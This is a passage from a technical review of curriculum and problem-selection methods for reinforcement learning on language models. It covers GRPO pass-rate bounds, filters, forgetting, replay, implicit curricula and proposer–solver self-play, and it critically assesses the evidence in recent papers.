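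The proof assumes that the overlap between two tokens' gradients is uncorrelated with the product of their advantages. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same bound without this assumption. The argument still requires small steps and rollout gradients that are about as long on hard problems as on medium ones. Foster and colleagues found a correlation of only about −0.03 between gradient length and learnability.

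They also measured the correlation between learnability and the squared length of the whole gradient. For an update that subtracts the average reward and doesn't divide by σ, it was 0.15 on GSM8K and 0.43 on MATH. For Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second network to predict rewards, it was 0.38 and 0.71, and even the higher figure leaves about half the variation unexplained.

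As Foster and colleagues point out, dividing by σ in GRPO fixes the average squared advantage at 1, so the bound no longer depends on learnability. The part of GRPO's update that would recur with new rollouts still shrinks in proportion to σ as the pass rate moves away from one half, but this bound is too loose to show it.

The bound is an upper limit on improvement, so it rules out large improvements at extreme pass rates but doesn't guarantee any at p = 0.5. Foster and colleagues conclude that prioritising learnability "maximises expected policy improvement", which is more than the theorem proves. Their limitations include a counterexample in which a question asks whether a coin someone just flipped landed heads or tails. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so the question has the highest possible learnability even though there is nothing to learn.

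### Bae and colleagues' bound

Bae and colleagues, whose filter keeps problems within a band of pass rates, justify it with a different calculation. They consider training with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the initial policy. The ideal policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). They measure its distance from the initial policy by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a right-or-wrong reward the distance is

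ln(1 − p + p × exp(1/β)) − p/β.

When β is large, this distance is approximately p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is greatest at p = 0.5. Bae and colleagues present this expression as a lower bound for every positive β, but their proof assumes that β is large, and the inequality fails without that assumption. For p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the supposed lower bound is 12.5, but the exact distance is 4.3.

The peak in distance to cover also shifts toward harder problems as the penalty weakens, from p = 0.42 at β = 1 to about p = 0.1 at β = 0.1. It is near 0.5 only if the penalty is so strong that the ideal policy barely differs from the initial one.

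Their abstract describes the result as a lower bound on expected policy improvement. However, the distance to an ideal policy doesn't show how far an update will move the model towards it. A problem that the model never solves has a distance of zero, because the ideal policy can only reweight answers that the initial policy already gives. The model may still learn a great deal from that problem once it has learned the necessary skill from others.

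### From the largest update to the most useful one

The gradient of the pass rate, derived earlier, is p(1 − p)(s₊ − s₋), where s₊ and s₋ are the average gradients of correct and wrong rollouts. A small step along it raises the problem's own pass rate by about

η × [p(1 − p)]² × ‖s₊ − s₋‖².

The pass rate determines only the middle factor. The last factor measures how systematically the correct rollouts differ from the wrong ones. In the coin question, with a new flip each time, they don't differ systematically, so the expected gain is zero.

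The same step changes the pass rate on another problem by η times the dot product of the two problems' gradients. This change can be positive, zero or negative, and neither problem's pass rate determines which. Suppose a model solves the digit-sum problem only half the time because it sometimes counts numbers with a leading zero, and gets a two-option history question right half the time by guessing. Both problems have a learnability of 0.25. Correcting the counting mistake may help with many other problems, while reinforcing the lucky guesses teaches the model at most one fact. Some methods for generating problems directly reward the overlap between gradients.

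Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn More with Less*, note that problems with equal pass rates can also differ in how confident the model is in its answers. It might give the tokens of a correct solution an average probability of 0.9 on one problem and 0.3 on another. Training pushes these probabilities towards 1, so the second problem can cause larger, less stable updates. Yi and colleagues prefer problems on which the model has high confidence in its correct answers and low confidence in its wrong ones. They report that training on 30% of the data, chosen this way, matched training on all of it. The online version of their method generates and marks rollouts for every problem in a batch before choosing, so it saves computation on updates but not on rollouts.

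Choosing problems by the model's uncertainty alone worked no better than choosing them at random in a pilot experiment by Yi and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a tenth of MATH, with five runs per method. Accuracy was 31.0% with randomly chosen problems and 30.8% with the problems whose solutions were most surprising to the model, compared with 33.2% for the full set.

*CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) ranked problems by how strongly they activated the 46 attention heads that seemed most specific to reasoning. This ranking explained only 1.6% of the variation in pass rates. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the tenth of problems with the weakest activation still beat training on a random tenth by 2.0 points on GSM8K, 2.9 on Minerva (undergraduate science) and 1.6 on OlympiadBench, averaged over five runs. That suggests pass rates miss part of what makes a problem useful for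 training, but it doesn't establish which part. Selecting with 46 arbitrary heads worked about as well on GSM8K, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on the problems with the strongest activation worked better.

### Silent groups waste computation

The first claim follows directly from GRPO's formula, since a group whose rollouts all receive the same reward produces no update. At most, those rollouts help a curriculum revise its estimate of the problem's pass rate.

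The training set with the fewest silent groups doesn't necessarily produce the best model. Chen, Jiao and colleagues trained the 7B model for 1,000 steps on several sets of problems. One was LIMR, an earlier selection of 1,389 olympiad problems whose rewards in a trial run had most closely followed the model's overall learning curve.

| Training problems | Silent groups at the end | Training reward at the end | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
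|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 7% | 0.78 | 85.4% | 15.4% |
| Tenth with the weakest activation | 28% | 0.27 | 85.8% | 14.9% |
| Random tenth | 40% | 0.47 | 83.8% | 16.5% |
| All 17,186 problems | 53% | 0.20 | 83.7% | 17.5% |

The full set had the most silent groups and the highest score on AIME, the hardest of the main benchmarks. Across all runs, the correlation between training reward and test accuracy was −0.18. The AIME scores in the table differ by fewer than two problems out of 60, and they provide no evidence that fewer silent groups led to better results on hard problems.

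Chen, Jiao and colleagues conclude from LIMR's result that selecting for intermediate difficulty can do worse than random selection on the hardest problems. The evidence is weak. LIMR trailed by 1.6 points over three paired runs, or about one problem. Its problems also came from a different collection, and they were selected by how rewards change rather than by pass rates near 0.5. By the end of training, the model succeeded in more than three-quarters of its attempts at LIMR's problems. Chen, Jiao and colleagues did build two sets by pass rate, but these averaged 0.25 and 0.92, so neither tested intermediate difficulty.

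### Does the middle speed up training?

LILO provides the most direct evidence on speed. Its pool of candidate problems was usually four times the batch size, and the model attempted each candidate eight times. Foster and colleagues added LILO to PPO, GRPO, and VinePPO, a PPO variant that generates extra completions to judge partly finished solutions. They used PPO and VinePPO to train Rho-Math, a one-billion-parameter model, and GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on ORZ57K, a collection of 57,000 mathematics problems.

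| Method | Training problems | Reduction in steps needed to match the ordinary run's best score | Final accuracy, ordinary | Final accuracy, LILO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 2.5 times | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| PPO | GSM8K | 1.9 times | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| VinePPO | MATH | 3.2 times | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 3.3 times | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 1.5 times | 35.5% | 37.1% |

Counting steps overstates the method's speedup, because each step requires more rollouts. With PPO, a step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so the gain on MATH falls from 2.5 times to about 2 times in actual time. With VinePPO, a step took 2,050 seconds instead of 2,000, a small increase because VinePPO already generates many completions. Foster and colleagues also describe a search that begins with two attempts per problem and makes further attempts on the promising ones. It found batches of nearly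 the same learnability with a quarter of the rollouts.

The advantage depends on having enough learnable problems. As VinePPO's accuracy on the GSM8K training problems approached 95%, a pool four times the batch size no longer contained enough of them, so Foster and colleagues had to double the pool.

Bae and colleagues' filter and Baroian and Berger's prompt replay also made early training faster. The claim is fairly well supported for small models and mathematics, provided that finding the problems doesn't use up the time saved.

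### Does the middle give a better final model?

LILO also raised final accuracy in all five comparisons, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. Some of the gain carried over to problems from other sources. For models trained on MATH, LILO raised accuracy on CollegeMath, a set of university problems, from 25.4% to 26.4% with PPO and from 26.9% to 28.8% with VinePPO. On OlympiadBench, the gains were 0.3 and 0.4 points.

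However, LILO did not change how well learning carried over from training problems to new ones. On GSM8K, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. When Foster and colleagues plotted training accuracy against test accuracy, runs with and without LILO fell roughly on the same line, but with LILO both accuracies rose faster and ended higher. Results were worse when they updated the set of learnable problems only occasionally, because the model overfitted badly to the problems it kept seeing.

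Oat-Zero-1.5B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning before it was trained with LILO. It still solved plenty of problems about half the time, but training on those problems barely improved it. The model might have lacked the capacity to learn more, or it might have forgotten old problems as it learned new ones.

Bae and colleagues found gains of similar size, up to 3.8 points for their 3B model and 2.2 for their 7B model. They also reported the 3B model's accuracy on each of MATH's five difficulty levels. Keeping only training problems with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 raised accuracy by about eight points on levels 3 and 4 and by 1.5 points on level 5, the hardest. On level 1, accuracy fell from 88% to 84%, a difference of two problems. Training on problems of intermediate difficulty seems to have helped most with test problems that were also intermediate.

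A larger gain comes from outside mathematics. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended questions, with another language model judging each answer against written criteria. Before training, they kept only questions where the model's pass rate was between 20% and 50%. The table compares otherwise identical training with and without this filter.

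| Benchmark | With the 20–50% filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 76.5 | 69.7 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 58.9 | 56.1 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 44.5 | 43.2 |
| IFEval (exact formatting instructions) | 82.3 | 82.8 |

Zhang and colleagues tried other bands and found that having a filter mattered far more than where its edges were. This fits the flat curve of 2√(p(1 − p)). Zhang and colleagues say that the unfiltered set contained questions that were too easy or too hard, or that gave little signal. Much of the gain may therefore come from removing these questions rather than from any special value of the 20–50% band. The rewards came from a judge that can make mistakes, so the result may not carry over to training with a verifier.

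Supervised training has no silent groups, so if middling problems are still better there, the reason can't be that GRPO ignores the others. Jia and colleagues split their 20,000 problems into thirds and trained Llama3.1-8B on worked solutions from one third at a time. When they split by pass rate p, the middle third generally gave the best results. But when they split by p(1 − p), the middle third was again the best, ahead of the third with the problems closest to p = 0.5. Training problems from the lower end of a measure tended to help more on easier benchmarks, and those from the upper end on harder ones.

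They also trained on all the problems in order of p(1 − p). Starting with the problems closest to p = 0.5 beat starting with those closest to 0 or 1 in 12 of 15 comparisons across three models and five benchmarks. It beat random order in 13 of the 15, by an average of 2.3 points. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern favours starting with problems near p = 0.5.

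Training on problems of middling difficulty may therefore produce a better final model, and it has seldom done much harm in these experiments. The gains are small compared with the noise and vary with the benchmark, and none of the studies tests whether they persist in large models trained for a long time.

### Does a difficulty order beat a random one?

A curriculum can also use every problem and change only the order. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested this on three kinds of artificial problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. The first kind was arithmetic word problems that require a chain of deductions, with difficulty measured by the number of steps. The second required combining many quantities in a single step. The third was puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, with difficulty measured by the number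 of characters. Because the problems were artificial, the models were also unlikely to have seen the answers before.

The models were trained on the easier levels and tested on harder ones. For the deduction chains, the training problems had one to five steps and the test problems had up to 18. In the easy-to-hard schedule, each phase of training used a single level. The comparison runs drew from all the training levels at random and received the same number of updates. The table shows accuracy on chains of 11 or more steps after training with GRPO.

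| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

The order of the problems made almost no difference, although training itself made a large one. Across six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, Mordig and colleagues found no consistent advantage for easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy or mixed schedules on any of the three kinds of problem. Response lengths also hardly changed with the order.

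One possible explanation is that GRPO partly creates its own curriculum, since most of its signal comes from problems of middling difficulty even in random order. That can't fully explain the result, because order made no consistent difference in supervised training either. Mordig and colleagues also measured difficulty by the structure of the problems rather than by pass rates, so their results don't rule out a benefit from schedules that follow the model's progress. When Chen, Lu and colleagues trained their 3B model on the Countdown puzzle, for example, a fixed easy-to-hard order did worse than random order, but their adaptive method did better. Because Mordig and colleagues compared final performance, a curriculum could still have reached the same result sooner.

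Jia and colleagues found larger effects of order, but the better order depended on the model. When they sorted problems by the number of reasoning steps, Gemma3-4B did better on four of five benchmarks when it started with the easiest problems, while Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B each did better on four of five when they started with the hardest.

### Learning progress

Graves instead chose problems by *learning progress*, the recent change in performance. Suppose problem A has stayed at p = 0.5 for 200 steps, while problem B has risen from 0.1 to 0.3. A rule based on learnability will choose A, while one based on learning progress will choose B. The learning-progress rule will also avoid the coin question, because performance on it never improves.

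Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, work out when it is best simply to practise the task with the greatest expected progress. They show that this is optimal if every task matters equally, practice on one task has no immediate effect on the others, and practice doesn't change how much the learner can gain from later training. Otherwise, the value of practising a task is

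progress on the task + progress on other tasks + progress it makes possible later,

with each task's progress weighted by its importance. Language models use the same weights for every problem, so they hardly ever satisfy the condition that tasks don't affect one another. Learning progress measures only the first term of the sum. Learnability is a cruder guide still, since it only limits how large that term can be.

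Pappalardo and colleagues tested these ideas on an agent in Craftax, a survival game, rather than on a language model. The agent had 256 possible goals, from collecting wood to reaching a dungeon. When all the goals counted equally, choosing goals by learning progress worked better than choosing them at random or choosing those of intermediate difficulty. They used *absolute* learning progress, which also prioritizes goals on which the agent is getting worse, so that it practises skills it has begun to forget.

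The method did much worse when only one goal counted. After about 1.5 billion steps in the game, the agent reached the dungeon in 2% of attempts and never managed to place a furnace or collect 64 pieces of wood. It had made no progress on these goals at first, so the rule had no progress to act on. Practising only the target goal also failed, and choosing goals of intermediate difficulty produced no success with the furnace or the wood.

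The researchers then asked a language model, before training, which goals were likely to help with others and which skills the agent would need before practising a goal directly would help. With this information, success rose to 44% for the dungeon, 79% for the furnace and 17% for the wood. On the wood goal, for example, the agent first practised collecting smaller amounts. Most of the benefit came from giving credit for progress on goals that would help with the target. Results varied widely across the five runs, but this is a clear case in which practising a task was useful mostly because it helped the agent learn other tasks.

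For language models, learning progress is also harder to measure than a pass rate because it is the difference between two noisy estimates. For a problem with a pass rate near 0.5, estimating that difference from two groups of eight rollouts gives a typical error of 0.25, far more than the pass rate is likely to change in a few steps. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 200 rollouts per measurement. Averaging over 100 similar problems, with eight rollouts per problem in each measurement, reduces the error to about 0.025. Learning progress is therefore more practical for choosing between categories of similar problems than between individual problems.

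## What happens when training changes the pass rates that steer it?

As training changes a model's pass rates, it also changes which problems the model learns from next. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) study how this feedback loop can cause trouble even when the set of problems is fixed and the verifier makes no mistakes. They point out that the loop exists even if training draws problems at random, because GRPO learns only from groups that mix correct and incorrect answers, and the policy determines which groups are mixed.

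### The feedback loop

Pass rates determine how much each problem contributes to an update and, if there is a curriculum, which problems the model attempts next. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so each update also changes pass rates on problems that contributed nothing to it.

The loop corrects itself on problems the model has nearly mastered. At a pass rate of 0.98, only 15% of groups of eight are mixed, so the problem mostly drops out of training. If updates from other problems lower its pass rate to 0.9, 57% of groups are mixed and the model gets more practice on it. This correction works only if the model still attempts the problem now and then.

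For problems the model rarely solves, the loop reinforces itself, because a problem gets less training as it becomes harder for the model. At a pass rate of 0.02, 15% of groups are again mixed, but at 0.005, only 4% are.

### A problem the model solves once in fifty attempts

Suppose a problem has a pass rate of 0.02 and the model makes eight attempts. All eight fail 85.1% of the time, exactly one succeeds 13.9% of the time, and two or more succeed 1.0% of the time. Plain GRPO can learn from the last two cases. A filter that keeps problems with measured pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 needs at least two successes, so it accepts this problem only about 1% of the time.

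| True pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Chance of passing the 0.2–0.8 filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 50% |

Training on the problem itself would do little even if the filter accepted every group. By the formula in the previous section, a small step on a problem raises its pass rate in proportion to [p(1 − p)]², which is about 160 times smaller at p = 0.02 than at p = 0.5. The problem's pass rate therefore depends mostly on training on other problems. If that training raises it to 0.1, the filter will accept 19% of the problem's groups, and the model can start learning from them.

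Larger groups help under plain GRPO. *CoScale-RL* (2026) multiplies the group size by the chance of a mixed group to get the average number of useful rollouts. At p = 0.02, that average is 1.2 for a group of 8 and 46 for a group of 64. But the filter becomes stricter as groups grow. With 64 rollouts, it requires 13 successes, which a problem with a pass rate of 0.02 will almost never produce.

Shen and colleagues describe a run that seems to have got stuck this way. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on addition puzzles in which each letter stands for a digit. Before training, the model succeeded in 0.4% of attempts but solved 22.4% of the test puzzles at least once in 64 attempts. Under standard training, the model largely stopped improving within 150 steps, and the share of training problems with mixed groups fell to zero, which left GRPO with nothing to learn from. The final model solved 31.8% of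 the test puzzles whether it had one attempt or 64, so it solved each puzzle either almost always or almost never.

A second run also trained on correct answers saved from earlier in the run and reached 58.6%, so the model was capable of solving many of the puzzles that the first run never learned. Average accuracy barely reflects this problem. When the pass rate on a puzzle drops from 0.02 to zero, accuracy on that puzzle falls by only two percentage points, but GRPO no longer has any correct answers to learn from. This result comes from one model on one kind of puzzle, and training did not get stuck this way on the other tasks that Shen and colleagues tested.

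### A steady pass rate can hide progress or decline

A curriculum that always picks problems the model solves half the time will pick different problems at step 0 and step 500. The pass rate in training stays near 0.5 throughout, whatever happens to the model's ability. These invented figures for a multiplication task show three possible runs:

| Run | Training pass rate, step 0 | Training pass rate, step 500 | Digits in selected problems, step 0 | Digits in selected problems, step 500 |
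|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model improves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| The model stays the same | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| The model gets worse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |

Only the number of digits, a reference difficulty, distinguishes the runs. Testing every checkpoint on the same problems would also distinguish them, and so would testing an old checkpoint on new batches, as Bae and colleagues did with their starting model.

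If training draws problems at random from a fixed pool, the average pass rate over all attempts measures progress on that pool. With a filter, the batch average no longer does so, because it leaves out the problems the model has mastered and those it never solves. Developers can still measure progress if they also record the results of the groups the filter rejects.

*Feature-Space Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning*, a student project from a Stanford course, gives a small example of drift. Saraiya trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers and tested it on a random sample of puzzles every ten steps. Among the puzzles it solved about half the time, the shortest solution used slightly more numbers later in training, with the average rising by less than 0.2 over 100 steps.

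### Stale estimates

Estimates based on old rollouts describe an earlier policy. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of estimating difficulty while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and checked each estimate against the failure rate in a new group of rollouts. All the existing methods were off by more than 0.25 on average, or two rollouts in eight, and their errors began to grow after about 40 steps. But two new groups from the same policy differed by about 0.17, so much of the error came from sampling noise rather than from outdated rollouts.

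Most of these methods learned faster than random selection, but their final accuracy on 500 test problems was only slightly higher (67.9% to 69.8%, compared with 67.4%). In one method, the model judged how hard each problem was. It overestimated the difficulty of easy problems, but the method still reached 69.8%, the same as Zhou and colleagues' method, which estimated difficulty more accurately. In this experiment, poor estimates seem to have slowed learning more than they reduced final accuracy.

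Zhou and colleagues update old results by giving each stored rollout a weight equal to its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, with limits on extreme values. Suppose two of eight old rollouts were correct. If the correct ones are now twice as probable and the wrong ones 0.8 times as probable, the new estimate of the pass rate is

(2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 6 × 0.8) = 0.45,

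instead of 0.25. The current model has to process the old rollouts again but doesn't have to write new ones.

This correction can't help a problem whose stored rollouts all failed, because its estimated pass rate will be zero whatever the weights. Zhou and colleagues intended their selection rule to keep some hard problems in training, but the formula as written never selects a problem whose estimate is exactly 0 or 1. An implementation would have to keep estimates strictly between 0 and 1 or set aside some attempts for neglected problems.

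Results on similar problems can also help keep difficulty estimates current. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) links problems with similar content and reasoning, so a new result on one also changes the estimates for its neighbours. This can update the estimate for a problem the model hasn't attempted recently, provided that neighbouring problems do become easier together.

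Saraiya's project compared a curriculum that kept updating its difficulty estimates during training with one that measured difficulty once at the start. The updated curriculum reached 56.9% accuracy, averaged over two training runs, and the other reached 49.4% in a single run. All three runs were tested on the same 50 puzzles.

The gain is hard to attribute to fresher estimates. The updating curriculum observed only about 3% of the 490,000 puzzles and gave all the others the same weight, so its choices were almost uniform. Two runs with uniform selection that differed only in random seed scored about 54% and 48%, a gap nearly as large as the one Saraiya attributes to updating.

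### Forgetting

Once a model has mastered a problem, GRPO stops training on it. Updates from other problems still change the model's weights, and the model can lose the ability to solve the problem it had mastered.

Another project from the same course is often the kind of result people have in mind when they warn about this. Li, in *Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, compared three ways of choosing Countdown puzzles for the same small model:

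| Choice of puzzles | Accuracy, three numbers | Accuracy, four numbers | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.2% | 33.4% | 53.0% |
| Three-number puzzles first, then all | 76.8% | 37.3% | 56.2% |
| Adaptive, favouring pass rates near 0.5 | 54.9% | 24.8% | 39.3% |

Li concludes that the model forgot easy puzzles because the adaptive curriculum stopped selecting them. But Li ran each method only once and tested on only 50 puzzles, 24 of them with three numbers. The explanation is also doubtful because accuracy fell by about a quarter on both kinds of puzzle, and neglecting easy puzzles should have hurt those most. In addition, the adaptive rule gave untried puzzles a weight of 4 and tried ones at most 0.3. If Li used the same 490,000 puzzles as Saraiya, 100 steps of 128 puzzles would have covered less than 3% of them, so nearly every puzzle would have been new and the rule would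 have had little chance to neglect mastered ones.

Larger studies provide better evidence. Shen and colleagues measure forgetting by comparing each problem's current pass rate with the best it has reached at any checkpoint. The *attained gain* is the average rise from the starting pass rate to the best one, and the *unrecovered loss* is the average fall from the best to the current one. So

change in accuracy = attained gain − unrecovered loss.

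For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 34.4%. This 10.7-point increase equals an attained gain of 28.2 points minus an unrecovered loss of 17.5 points. The model therefore improved far more during training than the increase in its final accuracy, though not on all the problems at once.

Shen and colleagues then added *replay*, which continues to train the model on its own earlier correct answers. These are some of their results:

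| Model and task | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GRPO with replay | Unrecovered loss, GRPO | Unrecovered loss, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 23.7% | 34.4% | 41.3% | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 15.5% | 23.1% | 25.5% | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B, mathematics | 12.3% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B, programming | 23.8% | 60.5% | 59.6% | 9.1 | 6.6 |
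| Qwen2.5-3B, knights and knaves | 6.5% | 93.4% | 96.6% | 5.7 | 2.4 |

Replay reduced forgetting in every row, but it also reduced the attained gain on mathematics, so final accuracy rose by less than one might expect from the table's last two columns. Each replay step also trained on extra examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

Picking the best of several noisy scores can exaggerate the loss. To check for this on problems used in training, Shen and colleagues used cross-fitting: they chose the best checkpoint with one set of samples and scored it with another. The loss still grew on mathematics but was small on programming.

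Shen and colleagues tested whether the order of training causes forgetting by using correct answers from reinforcement learning runs for supervised training. They trained one model on the answers in the order the run had produced them and another on the same answers shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and task, and lower final accuracy in four. The results were much the same when they included answers from groups in which every rollout was correct, so forgetting doesn't arise only because mastered problems stop contributing to the update.

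On mathematics and programming, forgetting was greatest among problems that Qwen2.5-3B had solved 10% to 25% of the time before training, rather than among the easiest ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* also reports that some problems the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable by the second pass through the data, but were unsolvable again by the twentieth. *RLoop* (2025) reports that newly solved problems outnumber lost ones early in training, but that the losses later catch up, so accuracy can level off while the model is still learning.

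### Reviewing mastered problems

A developer can have the model attempt old problems again instead of replaying old answers. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems with images and kept a queue of those it had solved in all eight rollouts. In every fifth batch, up to a tenth of the problems came from the queue. A problem left the queue if the model solved it every time again. Otherwise, it went to the back for another review.

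The model made at least one mistake in 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%). That figure alone doesn't show forgetting, because a model with a constant pass rate of 0.97 on a problem would make at least one mistake in 22% of groups of eight attempts. Qin and colleagues found stronger evidence in a controlled comparison. They started from the same checkpoint and had the model review the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the delayed group fell behind the immediate group in the share of problems still solved in all 16 attempts.

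Reviews made up about 2% of the training problems and raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 60.3% to 64.1%. Adding reviews gained 3.4 points with DAPO and 1.5 points with a curriculum that favours problems with high reward variance. Three further runs with reviews averaged 64.2%, but Qin and colleagues did not report repeat runs of plain GRPO.

The gain is surprisingly large, since only about one training group in 240 was a review that led to an update. Reviewing random earlier problems, whether or not the model had mastered them, gave 62.9%, about 70% of the gain. So revisiting old problems probably helps, but it may not be necessary to identify which ones the model has forgotten. Increasing reviews to 10% of the training problems gave only 62.8%, possibly because the reviews replaced new problems.

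### When easier problems unlock harder ones

Neglected problems can become learnable through practice on easier ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in a simplified setting. The task is to apply L instructions in sequence to a starting state, and the reward depends only on the final state. The model, a one-layer transformer, can already carry out a single instruction and must learn which instruction comes next.

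If Δ is roughly the model's reliability at each step, its chance of solving the whole problem is close to Δ^L, apart from lucky guesses. The training signal is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ).

The first factor makes the signal tiny for long problems until each step is reliable, and the second makes it fade once the model has little left to learn. The table shows Δ^L for three lengths, assuming the same reliability at each:

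| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 0.97 | 86% | 63% | 25% |

When training on 5-step problems raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.9, 15-step problems also become learnable, and training on those can then make 45-step problems learnable. Huang and colleagues call this an *implicit curriculum* because the model learns the problems from short to long even though the training data present all the lengths in random order.

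Training progresses smoothly from shorter to longer problems only if their lengths are close enough together. In the theory, a model with the same weights is less reliable at each step of a longer problem, so slightly longer problems still provide a signal when the shorter ones are nearly mastered. If the next length is much greater, the signal from the short problems almost disappears before the long ones become learnable. The theorems then predict a long plateau followed by a sudden jump.

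Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by training language models with GRPO to multiply numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B either on every length from 3 to 9 digits or only on 3, 6 and 9 digits. They trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B, on either 4, 6 and 10 digits or 4, 10 and 18. With small gaps, accuracy rose at one length after another. With large gaps, progress stalled between lengths, and accuracy at the longest length stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps, which shows the plateau but not the predicted jump. The larger model's two training sets also had different maximum lengths, so they differed in more than gap size.

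The theory gives a reason not to discard mastered problems too quickly. Across a large gap, the remaining signal from short problems eventually makes the long ones learnable. At a pass rate of 0.99, a group of eight is still mixed 8% of the time, but a filter with an upper limit of 0.8 would discard nearly all of these mixed groups. However, the theory considers only one kind of difficulty. Real problems can be hard because they need a fact or method that the easier ones never use, in which case practice on the easier ones may not help.

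### Does training at one difficulty help at another?

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, propose a way to measure this. If g_i and g_j are the gradients for difficulty levels i and j, the *relative transfer* from j to i is

(g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i).

A value of 1 means a small step on level j helps level i as much as a step on level i itself. A value of 0.25 means it helps a quarter as much, and a negative value means it harms level i.

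Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on three tasks, using worked solutions rather than reinforcement learning. In the mixed schedule, half the examples at each stage came from the current level and half were drawn at random from all levels.

| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random | Schedule based on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 23.1% |
| iGSM (artificial arithmetic problems) | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 42.8% |
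| KodCode (programming) | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 61.9% |

On Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles also helped with the easier ones, so the model could stop practicing those without forgetting them. Transfer from the hardest level was much weaker on the other two tasks, where schedules that kept easier examples did better. Ding and Ye's own schedule measures transfer during training and goes back to the levels that benefit least from what the model is currently training on. It did best on all three tasks, though by only 1.2 points on programming.

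The measure would need changes for RLVR. When the model has mastered a level, nearly all of that level's groups are silent and g_i is close to zero, so the ratio becomes unstable for the problems the model might forget. Using the dot product alone would avoid the division, but it is also zero for a silent group, even if training on other problems is about to make the model worse at that one.

Huang and colleagues' multiplication runs do show transfer under reinforcement learning. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained only on five-digit multiplication, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit problems, accuracy at that length passed 90% within 100 steps and also rose at neighbouring lengths. A model that cannot yet multiply five-digit numbers can therefore benefit more from practising on four-digit problems than on five-digit ones.

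## How is a model rewarded for writing problems at its own level?

All the methods so far choose among existing problems, so a model can run out of suitable ones. In self-play, a proposer writes new problems, and the training system rewards the proposer according to the solver's pass rate on them, s.

### The proposer–solver loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe a system in which one language model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. Its problems concern short Python programs. One round might go like this, with the digit-sum problem rewritten as a program:

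1. The system shows the proposer a few earlier problems and asks for a different one. The proposer writes a program that counts the three-digit numbers whose digits add up to n, and chooses the input n = 5.
2. Python runs the program and returns 15, which becomes the correct answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or return different results on two runs.
3. The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output in several separate attempts. If two of eight attempts give 15, then s = 0.25.
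4. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, or 0.75. The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is right.
5. The system updates the model on both roles together. The problem also joins a store of examples for later proposals.

Absolute Zero can also give the solver the output, 15, and have it find an input that produces that output. Both 5 and 23 are correct, and the system can check either one by running the program. In a third kind of task, the solver gets some inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

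*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes two copies of a model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays frozen. The proposer then writes 8,000 mathematics questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten attempts agree with its most common answer. The solver trains on these for 15 steps, and the cycle starts again.

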